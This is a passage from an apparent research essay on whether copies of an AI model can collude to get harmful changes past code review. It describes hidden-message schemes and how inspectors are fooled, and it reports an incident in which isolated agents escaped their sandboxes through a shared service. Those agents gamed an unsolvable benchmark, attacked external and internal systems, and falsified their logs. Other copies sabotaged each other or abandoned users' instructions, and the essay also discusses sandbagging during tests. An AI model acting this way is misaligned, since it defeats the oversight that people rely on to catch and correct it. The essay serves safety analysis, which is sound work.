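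Westphal and colleagues then restored detection. They reasoned that an evasive model disguises the secret by mixing it with incidental variation in how people phrase their requests. When they tested the models on requests that all followed one sentence template, both probes could again tell all five evasive models from the originals, while the models still sent the secrets accurately. So a detector that fails under some test conditions may succeed under others.

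Using such probes against collusion would be harder. To train a probe, the researchers needed many examples in which they already knew the secret. A developer looking for collusion would first have to guess what the copies might tell each other. The experiment also used a human attacker as the receiver, so it did not test whether a second copy could read the message.

### What do models hide without such training?

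Anthropic has looked for hidden content in Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning text. Paraphrasing a passage that contains a hidden message should keep the visible meaning but destroy most of the message. If the model was relying on the message, it should then perform worse.

For this test, according to Anthropic's system card for the model, researchers took 11,000 mathematics transcripts from training. They trained one version of the base model on the original reasoning and another on Claude Sonnet 4's paraphrases of it. The two versions did about equally well on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each question. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its mathematical reasoning. The reasoning came from a snapshot of the model taken before training ended, but Anthropic expects the final model to behave similarly.

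Using AIME 2025 may have made the test less sensitive. Opus 4.6 scored highly on that competition without written reasoning, which Anthropic's risk report attributes to leaked benchmark material. If the versions in the paraphrase test also benefited from the leak, they could have scored well even if paraphrasing removed something useful.

Anthropic argued that mathematics is among the subjects where hidden reasoning should help most, so a negative result there should apply more widely. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) disagrees. METR, an independent evaluator, thinks a model has no obvious reason to hide its algebra and would gain more from hiding simpler thoughts, such as whether to cheat on a task, because monitors might react to those.

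The test also covered only reasoning text, while the reviewer copy would read the author copy's ordinary output. Anthropic inferred from the reasoning results that Opus 4.6 does not generally put encoded content in its output either, but acknowledged doing so "without direct evidence". For the two copies, this claim about output matters more than the one about reasoning. Anthropic is also somewhat reassured that copies can reach each other only through monitored plain-text channels, but METR points out that text is not always easy to interpret. A string could look harmless to people and still affect a model, and if the monitor is also a model, the string might affect it too.

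Opus 4.6 can also do some hidden reasoning. It does slightly better on some problems when researchers replace its written reasoning with filler, such as "1 2 3" repeated many times. The filler contains nothing about the problem, but the model performs more computation while processing it. Anthropic considers this much less dangerous than ordinary reasoning, because the extra computation must happen almost entirely in parallel rather than in successive steps. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.6 solved about half of the mathematics problems that take people 2.4 minutes. When each problem appeared five times in its instructions, it solved about half of those that take people 3.3 minutes. This much hidden reasoning is probably not enough to invent a code, but it may be enough to recognise a mark.

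Training can also change how much a model reveals in its reasoning. If the reward depends on the content of the reasoning, a model may learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but the system card for Opus 4.6 reported an error that let reasoning affect the reward in under 0.01% of training episodes. Two months later, in a risk update on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that an error had exposed reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of that model's episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether it significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. A paraphrase test on Mythos Preview again found no drop in mathematics performance. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the error significantly reduces confidence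 that the reasoning (the "CoT", or chain of thought) would reveal an intent to misbehave. The paraphrase test cannot settle this, because it can detect content hidden in the text but not thoughts the model left out.

Anthropic's tests are evidence about what Opus 4.6 does by default. An inability argument needs strong elicitation, and METR notes that Anthropic's evidence on obfuscation does not use methods such as fine-tuning. Westphal and colleagues did use fine-tuning, and all five of their models learned to send hidden messages. These models were far weaker than the ones AI companies use to write code, so it would be surprising if a frontier model could not learn the same skill. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that some agents improvised covert channels without such training, while a monitor read every message.

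A developer could still reply that Westphal and colleagues gave their models a ready-made code, which the author copy and reviewer copy would not have. This is reasonable, but the developer could then no longer claim that hidden messages are impossible. The safety case would depend instead on the two copies being unable to settle on a code by themselves.

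## Can copies agree on a plan without communicating?

People who cannot talk to each other sometimes settle on the same plan. The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two had no way of arranging it. According to the American Economic Association, many of them chose noon under the clock in Grand Central Station. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option people pick without communicating because it stands out to each of them. Grand Central works as a meeting place mainly because each person expects the other to think of it.

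An author copy and a reviewer copy trying to collude have a similar problem. The author copy could mark its harmful changes in many ways, and the reviewer copy has to look for the right one.

In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) compared people who simply picked an answer with people who were trying to match a partner. The two groups answered some questions differently, as Schelling had expected. Someone who is just picking a number may name a favourite, while someone who wants to match a stranger may choose 1 because it comes first. So a match can come from shared preferences or from reasoning about the other person. Copies of a model already share the same preferences, so they may match without the reasoning that strangers often need.

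### The chance of a match

Let *pᵢ* be the probability that a copy picks option *i*. If two copies get the same prompt and pick separately, they both pick option *i* with probability *pᵢ²*, so

P(match) = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N².

If two copies choose independently from 100 equally likely options, the chance of a match is 1%. If instead one option gets 30% of picks, another gets 25%, and the other 98 share the rest evenly, the chance is much higher. The two favourites contribute 9% and 6.25%, and the rest add about 0.2%, so the chance of a match is about 15%.

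The author copy and the reviewer copy have different instructions, so they may prefer different options. If the author copy picks option *i* with probability *pᵢ* and the reviewer copy picks it with probability *qᵢ*, the chance that they match is the sum of *pᵢ × qᵢ* over all options. This chance is zero if each copy always picks the same option but the two copies' options differ. A developer who wants to argue that copies cannot agree should probably start with the difference in instructions, because the developer controls both sets.

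Evaluators also have to calculate the chance that two copies match separately for each prompt before averaging. Suppose every copy picks A on one half of the prompts and B on the other half. The pooled picks are split 50–50, which suggests that two copies match half the time, but they match every time.

### Matching without trying

Language models are very predictable when they have no reason to prefer any answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for random numbers 200 times in each format. It answered 42 in 78% of calls when choosing between 1 and 100, and 7 in 97% of calls when choosing between 1 and 10. Squaring those rates shows that two copies would match at least 61% of the time in the first case and 94% in the second. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model answered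 37 in 52% of calls, so two copies would still match more than a quarter of the time.

Training models to follow instructions seems to cause much of this. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) calculated the exact probability that open models assign to each number instead of sampling their answers. In all 15 comparable pairs of models, the instruction-trained version was less random than the version without that training. One small Google model put practically all its probability on 17 when asked for a number from 1 to 30 in a fixed answer format. But favourites varied between models. For ranges above 10, no number was the favourite in more than 42% of the tests on instruction-trained models. Two copies of the same model are therefore better placed to agree on a number without communicating than two different models are.

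A larger set of options does not reliably remove the advantage. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Claude 4.6 kept producing the same "random" four-digit PIN out of 10,000 possibilities. The effect is milder in free text. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 between two answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models, where 1 means the same.

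None of these models was trying to match anything, so copies can converge without mentioning each other in reasoning that a monitor could check. But two copies that both think of 42 have not yet agreed that the reviewer will pass any change containing 42. Shared weights only make it easier for the reviewer copy to guess which signal the other would use, and it still has to suspect that a signal exists and decide to act on it.

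The developer, or anyone else with access to the model, can give another copy the same instructions as the copy that wrote the changes, ask it many times how it would mark a change for another copy to recognize, and search the real changes for the most common answers. This works if the copy answers honestly.

### How models compare with people

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave models 28 questions that economists had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offers a short list, such as five US states and Canadian provinces or five prizes. There are three versions of the task:

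- **Pick:** choose any option.
- **Guess:** name the option that a partner will choose.
- **Coordinate:** choose the same option as a partner who is also trying to match.

The study covers more than 20 models, and the main analysis uses seven open ones from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss families. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, answering at random scores about 1, and giving the same answer every time scores 5.

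| Average score | People | Three Llama models, pooled | Two Qwen models, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People improved by 65% in Amsterdam and 82% in Nottingham when they went from picking to coordinating. The models improved by only 8–13%, because they already agreed often when just picking. The models' success looks more like shared habit than skill at predicting a partner. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models across the three families, people did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions.

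When asked to coordinate on one of five prizes, people overwhelmingly chose "win money" and scored 4.33, while the models leaned towards chocolate and scored 2.71. That was slightly worse than the 2.80 the models scored without being asked to coordinate. More reasoning did not help. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, which failed because the researchers had shuffled the lists. In code review, the two copies would see the same file in the same order, so choosing the first option might work quite well.

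A single hint could greatly improve coordination. On a question about five times of the week, an instruction to consider what is culturally relevant raised the models' coordination score to 4.74, equivalent to matching 95% of the time. A developer that tests copies with one plain prompt could therefore badly underestimate their ability to coordinate.

Aharon and colleagues also tried a bargaining game, in which two players separately divide up disks on a board and both lose points on every disk they disagree about. Pairs of people earned about 51 points between them. When a model's choices were paired with recorded human choices, the pair earned about 61. In a third task, models looked at terrain maps and predicted where 65 missing hikers had been found. Hints about landmarks helped only when the hiker had ended up near one.

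The models in the list experiment knew only that their partner was another language model, but in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that the other player was running the same model. The copies then played one-round games from a table of payoffs, without communicating. A score of 0 means they did as well as standard game theory predicts for players who cannot coordinate (using the worst predicted result if there are several), and 1 means they reached the best joint result. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.86–1.00 in four of the seven. The other 11 models, all open and much smaller, usually scored above 0, but their scores varied a lot.

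Copies found it hardest to choose *different* actions, because identical reasoning leads them to the same one. Several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 on such games, where −1 is the worst possible result. This difficulty probably gives little protection in code review, because the developer has already given the copies different roles. Most models also did worse than the game-theory baseline in games between teams of two or three copies with three actions to choose from. Adding more reviewer copies might therefore make collusion harder, but the researchers left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost.

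A payoff table also makes coordination easier by showing both players which outcome is best for them. Copies trying to slip a change through review would have to come up with the options themselves.

### A sender, a receiver and an inspector

Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) ran a test much closer to this in *For Your Eyes Only*. A sender copy sees two words, learns which one is the target, and writes a description of each. A receiver copy of the same model, with no access to the sender's context, sees the words and descriptions and has to name the target. Both copies know the rules and that the other is the same model, but nobody gives them a code.

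The researchers used 300 pairs of words: 100 pairs of near-synonyms, 100 of abstract words and 100 of concrete words. They played each pair twice, with a different word as the target each time, and counted a success only if the receiver was right both times. A receiver that guesses at random would succeed on 25% of pairs on average. A receiver that always names the first word would fail on every pair, so a fixed preference can't be mistaken for communication.

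In the unrestricted version, the sender could write anything, and models often just stated which word was the target. In the restricted version, the sender was told that an independent inspector model, which had no information about the game, would reject any obvious pointer. The inspector was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The last column of the table counts every flagged trial as a failure.

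| Pairs with both answers right | Unrestricted | Told to be subtle | Told to be subtle, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.00% | 96.33% | 91.67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.67% | 65.00% | 64.00% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.33% | 53.67% | 38.67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.67% | 39.00% | 36.67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.67% | 39.00% | 36.67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.33% | 24.00% | 23.33% |
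| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.00% | 8.67% | 4.67% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost equally well on all three kinds of words. If its two attempts at each pair were independent, its score of 91.67% means it got a single message past the inspector and understood it about 96% of the time.

This result weakens one reply that a developer could make to the experiments by Westphal and colleagues, namely that the models learned to hide messages using a code the researchers supplied. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out a signal themselves, with no training for the task and no chance to talk first, so a developer using that model could not claim that its copies are unable to settle on a signal. Most of the other models did much worse, which may or may not be reassuring.

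Shirnin and Kudelya also ran two small experiments with three of the models and 30 of the word pairs. In one, the sender had to mislead the receiver into naming the wrong word, while the receiver tried to find the right one. When told to be subtle, Gemini 3.1 Pro misled its copy on all 30 pairs. Qwen 3.6 Plus misled its copy on 40.00% after filtering, and gpt-oss-120b on 23.33%, about what chance would give. This is not collusion, because only one copy knows the plan, but an author copy that can reliably mislead an honest reviewer copy would not need to collude with it.

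The other experiment paired different models. The sender did not know that another company's model would read its descriptions.

| Successes out of 30 pairs, after filtering | Read by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Read by gpt-oss-120b | Read by Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 21 | 16 |
| Written by gpt-oss-120b | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| Written by Qwen 3.6 Plus | 18 | 12 | 30 |

Shirnin and Kudelya conclude that models coordinate better with their own copies than with other models. That seems likely, given how much favourites differ between models, but the table exaggerates the difference. Copies score 30 out of 30 because the researchers chose pairs on which all three models had already succeeded with their own copies. Over the full 300 pairs, gpt-oss-120b succeeded with its own copy only 38.67% of the time after filtering. A fair comparison would need word pairs chosen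 without regard to which models had succeeded on them. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro understood most of what the other two models wrote, so replacing the reviewer copy with a different model may not block signals if the replacement is good at reading them.

### What the failures prove

The test in *For Your Eyes Only* is too optimistic for a safety case in some respects, making copies look less able to collude than they are, and too pessimistic in others, making them look more able.

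The token budget makes these results look too reassuring. The sender had 2,500 tokens for everything it wrote, including its reasoning, and unfinished answers counted as failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 98.33% to 24.00% when it had to be subtle, which Shirnin and Kudelya attribute mainly to long loops of reasoning that used up the budget. A model that finished only a quarter of the pairs and got them all right would score 25%, about the same as one that guessed. The result therefore shows little about what DeepSeek V4 Pro could do with 25,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash also ran out of tokens sometimes, so its 64% may be an underestimate too.

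The limited elicitation has the same effect. Each model got one fixed prompt for each role, with no training on the task and no chance to practise.

Telling both copies the rules makes the test overstate how easily they would coordinate in ordinary work. The receiver was told that the descriptions contained a deliberate signal and that its own earlier self had written them. A reviewer copy at work would have to suspect this unprompted. For an inability argument, however, this help provides a margin of safety, because copies that fail with it are even less likely to succeed without it.

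The weak inspector also makes the filtered scores too pessimistic. GPT-4o-mini did not know that there was a game and was told to flag only explicit and obvious pointers. A stronger model that knew what to look for would presumably have caught more. The researchers checked 100 of its decisions by hand, but only for whether it had followed those lenient instructions, not for whether a suspicious expert would have noticed the signal. The senders also explained their plan in writing before they wrote the descriptions, but the inspector judged only the descriptions. A company that reads its models' reasoning would see the plan in that explanation.

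For a claim that copies cannot agree on a signal, the unfiltered column is the relevant one, because the inspector matters less to that claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.33% in that column. The filtered column is relevant to whether overseers would catch the copies.

The game was also easier than code review because every trial contained a signal, and the receiver only had to decide which of two words it indicated, which takes one bit. A reviewer copy has to pick out a few marked changes among many unmarked ones, and a mark that allows this without being noticed takes roughly ten bits. Copies that play the word game almost perfectly might still be unable to agree on such a mark.

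### A test whose failure would count

A better test would use real code review. The author copy tries to get harmless but forbidden changes through, and the reviewer copy tries to pass them while flagging similar changes that people wrote. Without the flagging requirement, the reviewer could succeed by passing everything.

Some of the author copy's changes will get through simply because they are hard to spot. To correct for this, the developer can show the same changes to an honest reviewer copy with ordinary instructions. Suppose the results are as follows.

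| Share of changes passed | Written by the author copy | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer copy told to collude | 40% | 5% |
| Honest reviewer copy | 6% | 4% |

Trying to collude raised the pass rate by 34 percentage points for the author copy's changes and by 1 point for the others. The 33-point difference measures how well the copies coordinated. A difference near zero would mean that the reviewer copy could not distinguish the author copy's changes from the others.

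The developer would run this test with three levels of help:

1. **A ready-made plan.** The researchers give both copies a signal that they know can work. The copies should succeed here. If they don't, the task may be too hard for reasons unrelated to agreement, or the budget too small.
2. **The rules but no plan.** Both copies know the aim and know that the other is a copy, but they have to find a signal separately.
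3. **A general instruction.** The reviewer copy knows only that it should help copies of itself if it can. It does not know whether this author copy is attempting anything.

Success at level 1 followed by failure at level 2 would support the claim, because it would show that the copies can use a signal but cannot agree on one. Failure at level 3 alone would show much less, because the reviewer copy might not have looked for a signal.

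Before counting a failure at level 2, the developer should raise the token budget until more tokens stop improving the score, and report unfinished attempts separately. It should try many prompts, including hints like the one that raised the models' matching rate to 95% in the experiments by Aharon and colleagues. It should also train the copies, changing the codebase and the available signals in every round, and then test them on new ones. Two copies trained together on the same task may memorise a code that the deployed copies would not have, whereas varied training would come closer to teaching the general skill of guessing what a copy will choose. None of this helps if the model fails on purpose, so the developer needs separate evidence to rule that out.

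The inspectors should be people and strong models with knowledge of the game and access to both the copies' reasoning and their code. Their results should stay out of the level 2 score. If the copies agree on a signal and the inspectors catch it every time, the developer has evidence that collusion would be caught, but the result also shows that the copies can collude.

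## Does keeping copies apart stop them from coordinating?

Two copies may settle on the same signal without any contact, but they are less likely to arrive separately at the same long plan. Anthropic relies on this in its case for Claude Opus 4.6, arguing that the model reasons too weakly without visible output for each copy to repeatedly work out the same complex plan unnoticed. One copy would therefore have to send the plan to the others. If people and monitors read every channel between copies, they should notice the plan before it spreads far.

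The strongest version of the argument is that a copy that starts to misbehave is very unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe within one session, so it has to recruit others. It could pass on a plan, including the signals for coordinating it, or the unusual text that made it misbehave. It could put these into code or an internal message, or ask a user to post them online. Employees or automatic monitors watch all of these plain-text channels. Anthropic expects that if a large piece of such information reached hundreds of copies over a few days, at least one person would probably come across it. Most routes to catastrophe would take at least that long to become irreversible, which leaves time to intervene. The first attempt might also fail conspicuously, with the receiving copies behaving erratically.

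The argument gets stronger as the conspiracy grows. Suppose each copy that receives the plan adds an independent 1% chance that somebody spots it. If the plan reaches 300 copies, the chance that someone spots it is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If it reaches two copies, the chance is 2%. Collusion in code review takes only two copies, the author and the reviewer, so the argument gives little protection there. Anthropic applies the argument only to complex plans and to spread across many copies. Anthropic also concedes that its automatic monitors do not cover every internal use of the model and that it had not tested them end to end.

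Even against a large group, the argument assumes that the developer knows every channel between the copies and that somebody reads those channels, understands what is there, and acts in time. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how each assumption can fail.

### How isolated agents found each other

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Each agent had its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), with no intended way to contact the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents contacted each other anyway and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where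 developers share AI models and datasets.

The sandboxes were separate, but all the agents fetched software packages from the same internal service, where they could see traces of each other's activity and leave text. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the service to post a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Other agents had started a message board about five hours earlier in another part of the same service, but the founder of this one did not know about it. It is unclear why agents settled on the later board. It probably lay where stuck agents were already looking, and each new message then gave the next arrival more reason to stay, so in effect it became a focal point. Some of the board's conventions developed similarly. Two agents separately thought of a personal mailbox, about five hours apart. Nobody wrote to the first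 mailbox, but the second came into use and other agents later adopted the idea.

The agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared context because they were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. These exchanges support METR's objection that people cannot always interpret plain text.

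The agents' training had also prepared them for this. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it trains models to work together through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channels, and training reinforced the habit. Over one training run for the research model, unauthorised communication stayed about as frequent but became more serious. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents later. The copies had all learned that other agents might be within reach before the sandboxes separated them. A developer who claims isolation should therefore check what copies could do during training as well as in use.

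### Why agents worked for the group

Many agents named themselves after their tasks, which helped those with identical tasks find each other. Some formed teams with what they called their "exact duplicates". The agent that founded the main board had a limited compute budget and handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator.

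Agents with different tasks cooperated too, because most of them were trying to get a passing score on a task that could not be done. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct strings without doing the tasks. They did not just submit the strings, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject the answers, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

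Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs. Agents with time left recruited others that had almost used up their budgets, sometimes under considerable pressure. Many volunteers believed they had already seen the answer in a way that would disqualify them, and deterrence is weak when agents have so little to lose. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, but agreed after deciding that its own prospects were probably close to zero anyway.

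Self-interest does not fully explain the agents' behavior, though, because they routinely shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. But the agent that first proposed one of the risky experiments withdrew from it minutes before submitting its own work, because it judged the danger to its score too great.

Very few agents objected to the attack. Some wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none that had done so. This is evidence against any plan that relies on an honest copy to report a dishonest one.

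### Who noticed, and when

People at OpenAI saw signs of the message boards well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Started leaving requests for each other during training | Did not yet know |
| About 26 May | Used what they had shared to reach the internet | An internal team saw board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Used a board during a cybersecurity test | Staff traced a security alert to the test and let it continue |
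| 4–6 July | Overloaded the shared service | Took the service offline and replaced it, which erased the board |
| 8 July | Set up new boards | Had restarted the tests a day earlier |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Did not yet know |
| 19–20 July | Broke into some of OpenAI's own systems | Noticed, and linked its agents to the attack |

Almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the response that ended the tests. Staff who handled the June alert understood that agents were using the service as a message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp how important this was in early July. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Anthropic's argument depends on somebody both noticing the spread and treating it as an emergency, and in this case the second condition failed at least twice.

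The arithmetic above, in which each extra copy raises the chance of discovery, holds only if people or monitors read what the copies receive. The test agents had no human users, so 1,200 of them on a message board added no more human readers than two would have.

OpenAI points out that the tests ran without the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. This is a reasonable defence of the isolation argument, which Anthropic makes only for deployments with safeguards similar to its own. However, these agents were easy to catch. They tried hard to fool the automated scorer and get past security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were hiding from people. Copies that wanted to deceive their overseers would presumably be more careful.

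### What the investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could redact confidential details. Their remit did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or the earlier activity in training.

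They had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agents that had written them. They found a definite or likely author for 99. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, was much less complete. When OpenAI checked about 300 messages related to the attack, it could trace only a quarter to that set. A developer who looks for collusion only in a selection of suspicious transcripts could likewise miss most of it.

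The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. That model had produced 122 of the transcripts, so copies were sometimes checking the work of other copies. The analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues caught no lies, but they were not confident that they would have caught one.

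The records were also imperfect, because agents had falsified part of the log of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. A safety case that uses logs to show that copies never made contact must also show that the copies could not alter the logs.

### From 1,200 agents to one pair

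The incident shows that separate sandboxes don't always prevent copies from communicating. It is weaker evidence about whether an author copy and a reviewer copy would collude. The agents wrote to each other openly, so the incident doesn't show whether they could have hidden their messages from an attentive reader. They also shared a reason to cheat, whereas a reviewer copy gains nothing from letting a harmful change through unless it shares the author copy's aim. None of the agents was assigned to check another's work, so none had to violate that duty to help the group.

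The chance that at least one copy finds a usable channel also grows with the number of copies. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.02% for a single pair and about 95% for 30,000 copies. A company that uses a pair of copies for each code change reaches 30,000 copies after 15,000 changes, though they don't all run at once. If a shared service keeps whatever earlier copies left there, every later pair can use a channel that one copy found.

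Erasing shared storage between reviews would help, but it would not remove the copies' tendency to look for a channel. OpenAI erased the first board on 6 July, and agents had built two new ones by the end of 8 July. The developer would also need a list of every service that both copies can reach, including routine ones like package stores and test logs. It could then have one copy leave a harmless message in each service and check whether the other finds it. To test the overseers, it could spread a harmless imitation of a plan among working copies and measure how long people take to stop it.

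### When copies compete

Even with every side channel removed, copies could still coordinate through the work itself, which the reviewer copy has to read. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents sold goods in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list, which Anthropic also calls collusion. Matching prices alone would not prove collusion, since competing sellers with the same costs also tend towards the same price. A better measure is how far that price stays above cost. Even so, the agents needed only each other's public output to coordinate their prices.

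Copies may also find each other by habitually making the same choices. In another of these experiments, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. Two agents picked at random from the 30 would have matched at least 35% of the time. If copies choose hiding places as predictably as they choose names, they will sometimes look in the same one.

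Some of Anthropic's results point the other way. In one task, the researchers divided the facts about a decision among four agents. The facts given to all four favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was given to only one agent. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Most of these models were therefore poor at acting on something that only one member of the group knew. An author copy that has hidden a flaw faces a similar problem, because it has to get the reviewer copy to act on a fact that only the author copy knows.

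In one experiment, researchers gave three copies of one Claude model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about each other. They ran this 120 times per model, for four hours each time. The copies soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, shut down each other's programs and sometimes locked each other out of the machine. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one copy winning by force or with no settlement.

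So having the same weights does not make copies loyal to each other. A developer might therefore give the reviewer copy a goal that conflicts with the author copy's, such as finding as many faults as possible. That might work quite well with Opus 4.6, but 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had already locked out the others. Many of the truces across models were what an overseer would want, because the copies cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the copies organised a contest to see whose version ran best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions and accepted the result. If an author copy and a reviewer copy settled their conflict this way, the reviewer would stop doing its job without any hidden message or prior plan.

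## Do failed tests show inability, or a model that did not try?

Suppose a developer tells two copies the rules of a code-review test, leaves them to find a signal separately, and they fail. They may be unable to do it, but a poor prompt, too little time, or a refusal to do part of the task could produce the same score. The copies could also get that score by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below their ability.

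How much the failure proves depends on the chance that the test would have revealed the ability if the copies had it. Call that chance *e*, and assume that copies without the ability always fail. Then

P(can | failed) = P(can) × (1 − e) / [P(can) × (1 − e) + 1 − P(can)].

If a developer starts out 50% sure that the copies can collude, a failed test lowers that to 9% when *e* is 90%, but only to 41% when *e* is 30%. Repeating the test adds little if the copies keep failing for the same reason, since a thousand runs with one bad prompt still test only that prompt. If the copies sandbag every time, *e* is zero.

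### Prompts, refusals and fine-tuning

Better prompts can greatly improve results when a model is willing but hasn't found a good approach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, describes a test of whether models can follow instructions about their own written reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. A prompt from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, raised Mythos 5's score at high reasoning effort more than it raised any other model's score in the comparison. It is hard to know when to stop searching for prompts, because the best one found so far may be far from the best possible one.

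Developers deal with refusals by testing a "helpful-only" variant, a version of the model without the training that makes it decline harmful requests. This doesn't always remove the model's reluctance. In two transcripts from a biology test, the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5 accepted a harmful task but wrote in its reasoning that it should not try too hard at the most dangerous part. Anthropic doubts that this affected its conclusions much, partly because the variant was open about the weaknesses of its work. But a variant that agrees to help two copies collude could hold back in the same way.

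Fine-tuning on the task relies less on the model's cooperation, because it changes the weights directly. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Roger, 2024) tested how well this works by hiding abilities in models and then trying to recover them. The models used these abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the abilities completely without the password. Training on one hidden ability could also recover others, even ones locked with a different password.

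These results are encouraging, but the locked models were not trying to hide their abilities. Roger also warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, for example when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating the task. Collusion between copies has this problem because no person can demonstrate it.

One substitute is to train a model on its own successes. Anthropic tried this with Mythos 5, using transcripts in which the model had completed a harmful task without a monitor noticing, and then tested it on different tasks. The training clearly improved its performance, but less than a better prompt did, and it made the model decline the harmful task more often. Fine-tuning is therefore not always the strongest form of elicitation, and a developer who used it alone would have underestimated this model.

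Another substitute is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the task many times and training rewards its successes. A model could resist this by not trying. Suppose it would succeed in 1% of honest attempts. If it tried every time, 10,000 attempts would produce about 100 successes. If it tried only one time in 1,000, the expected number of successes would fall to 0.1, and training would probably have nothing to reinforce. Demonstrations avoid this problem because the model doesn't have to find the behaviour itself.

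### How good was the elicitation of Mythos Preview?

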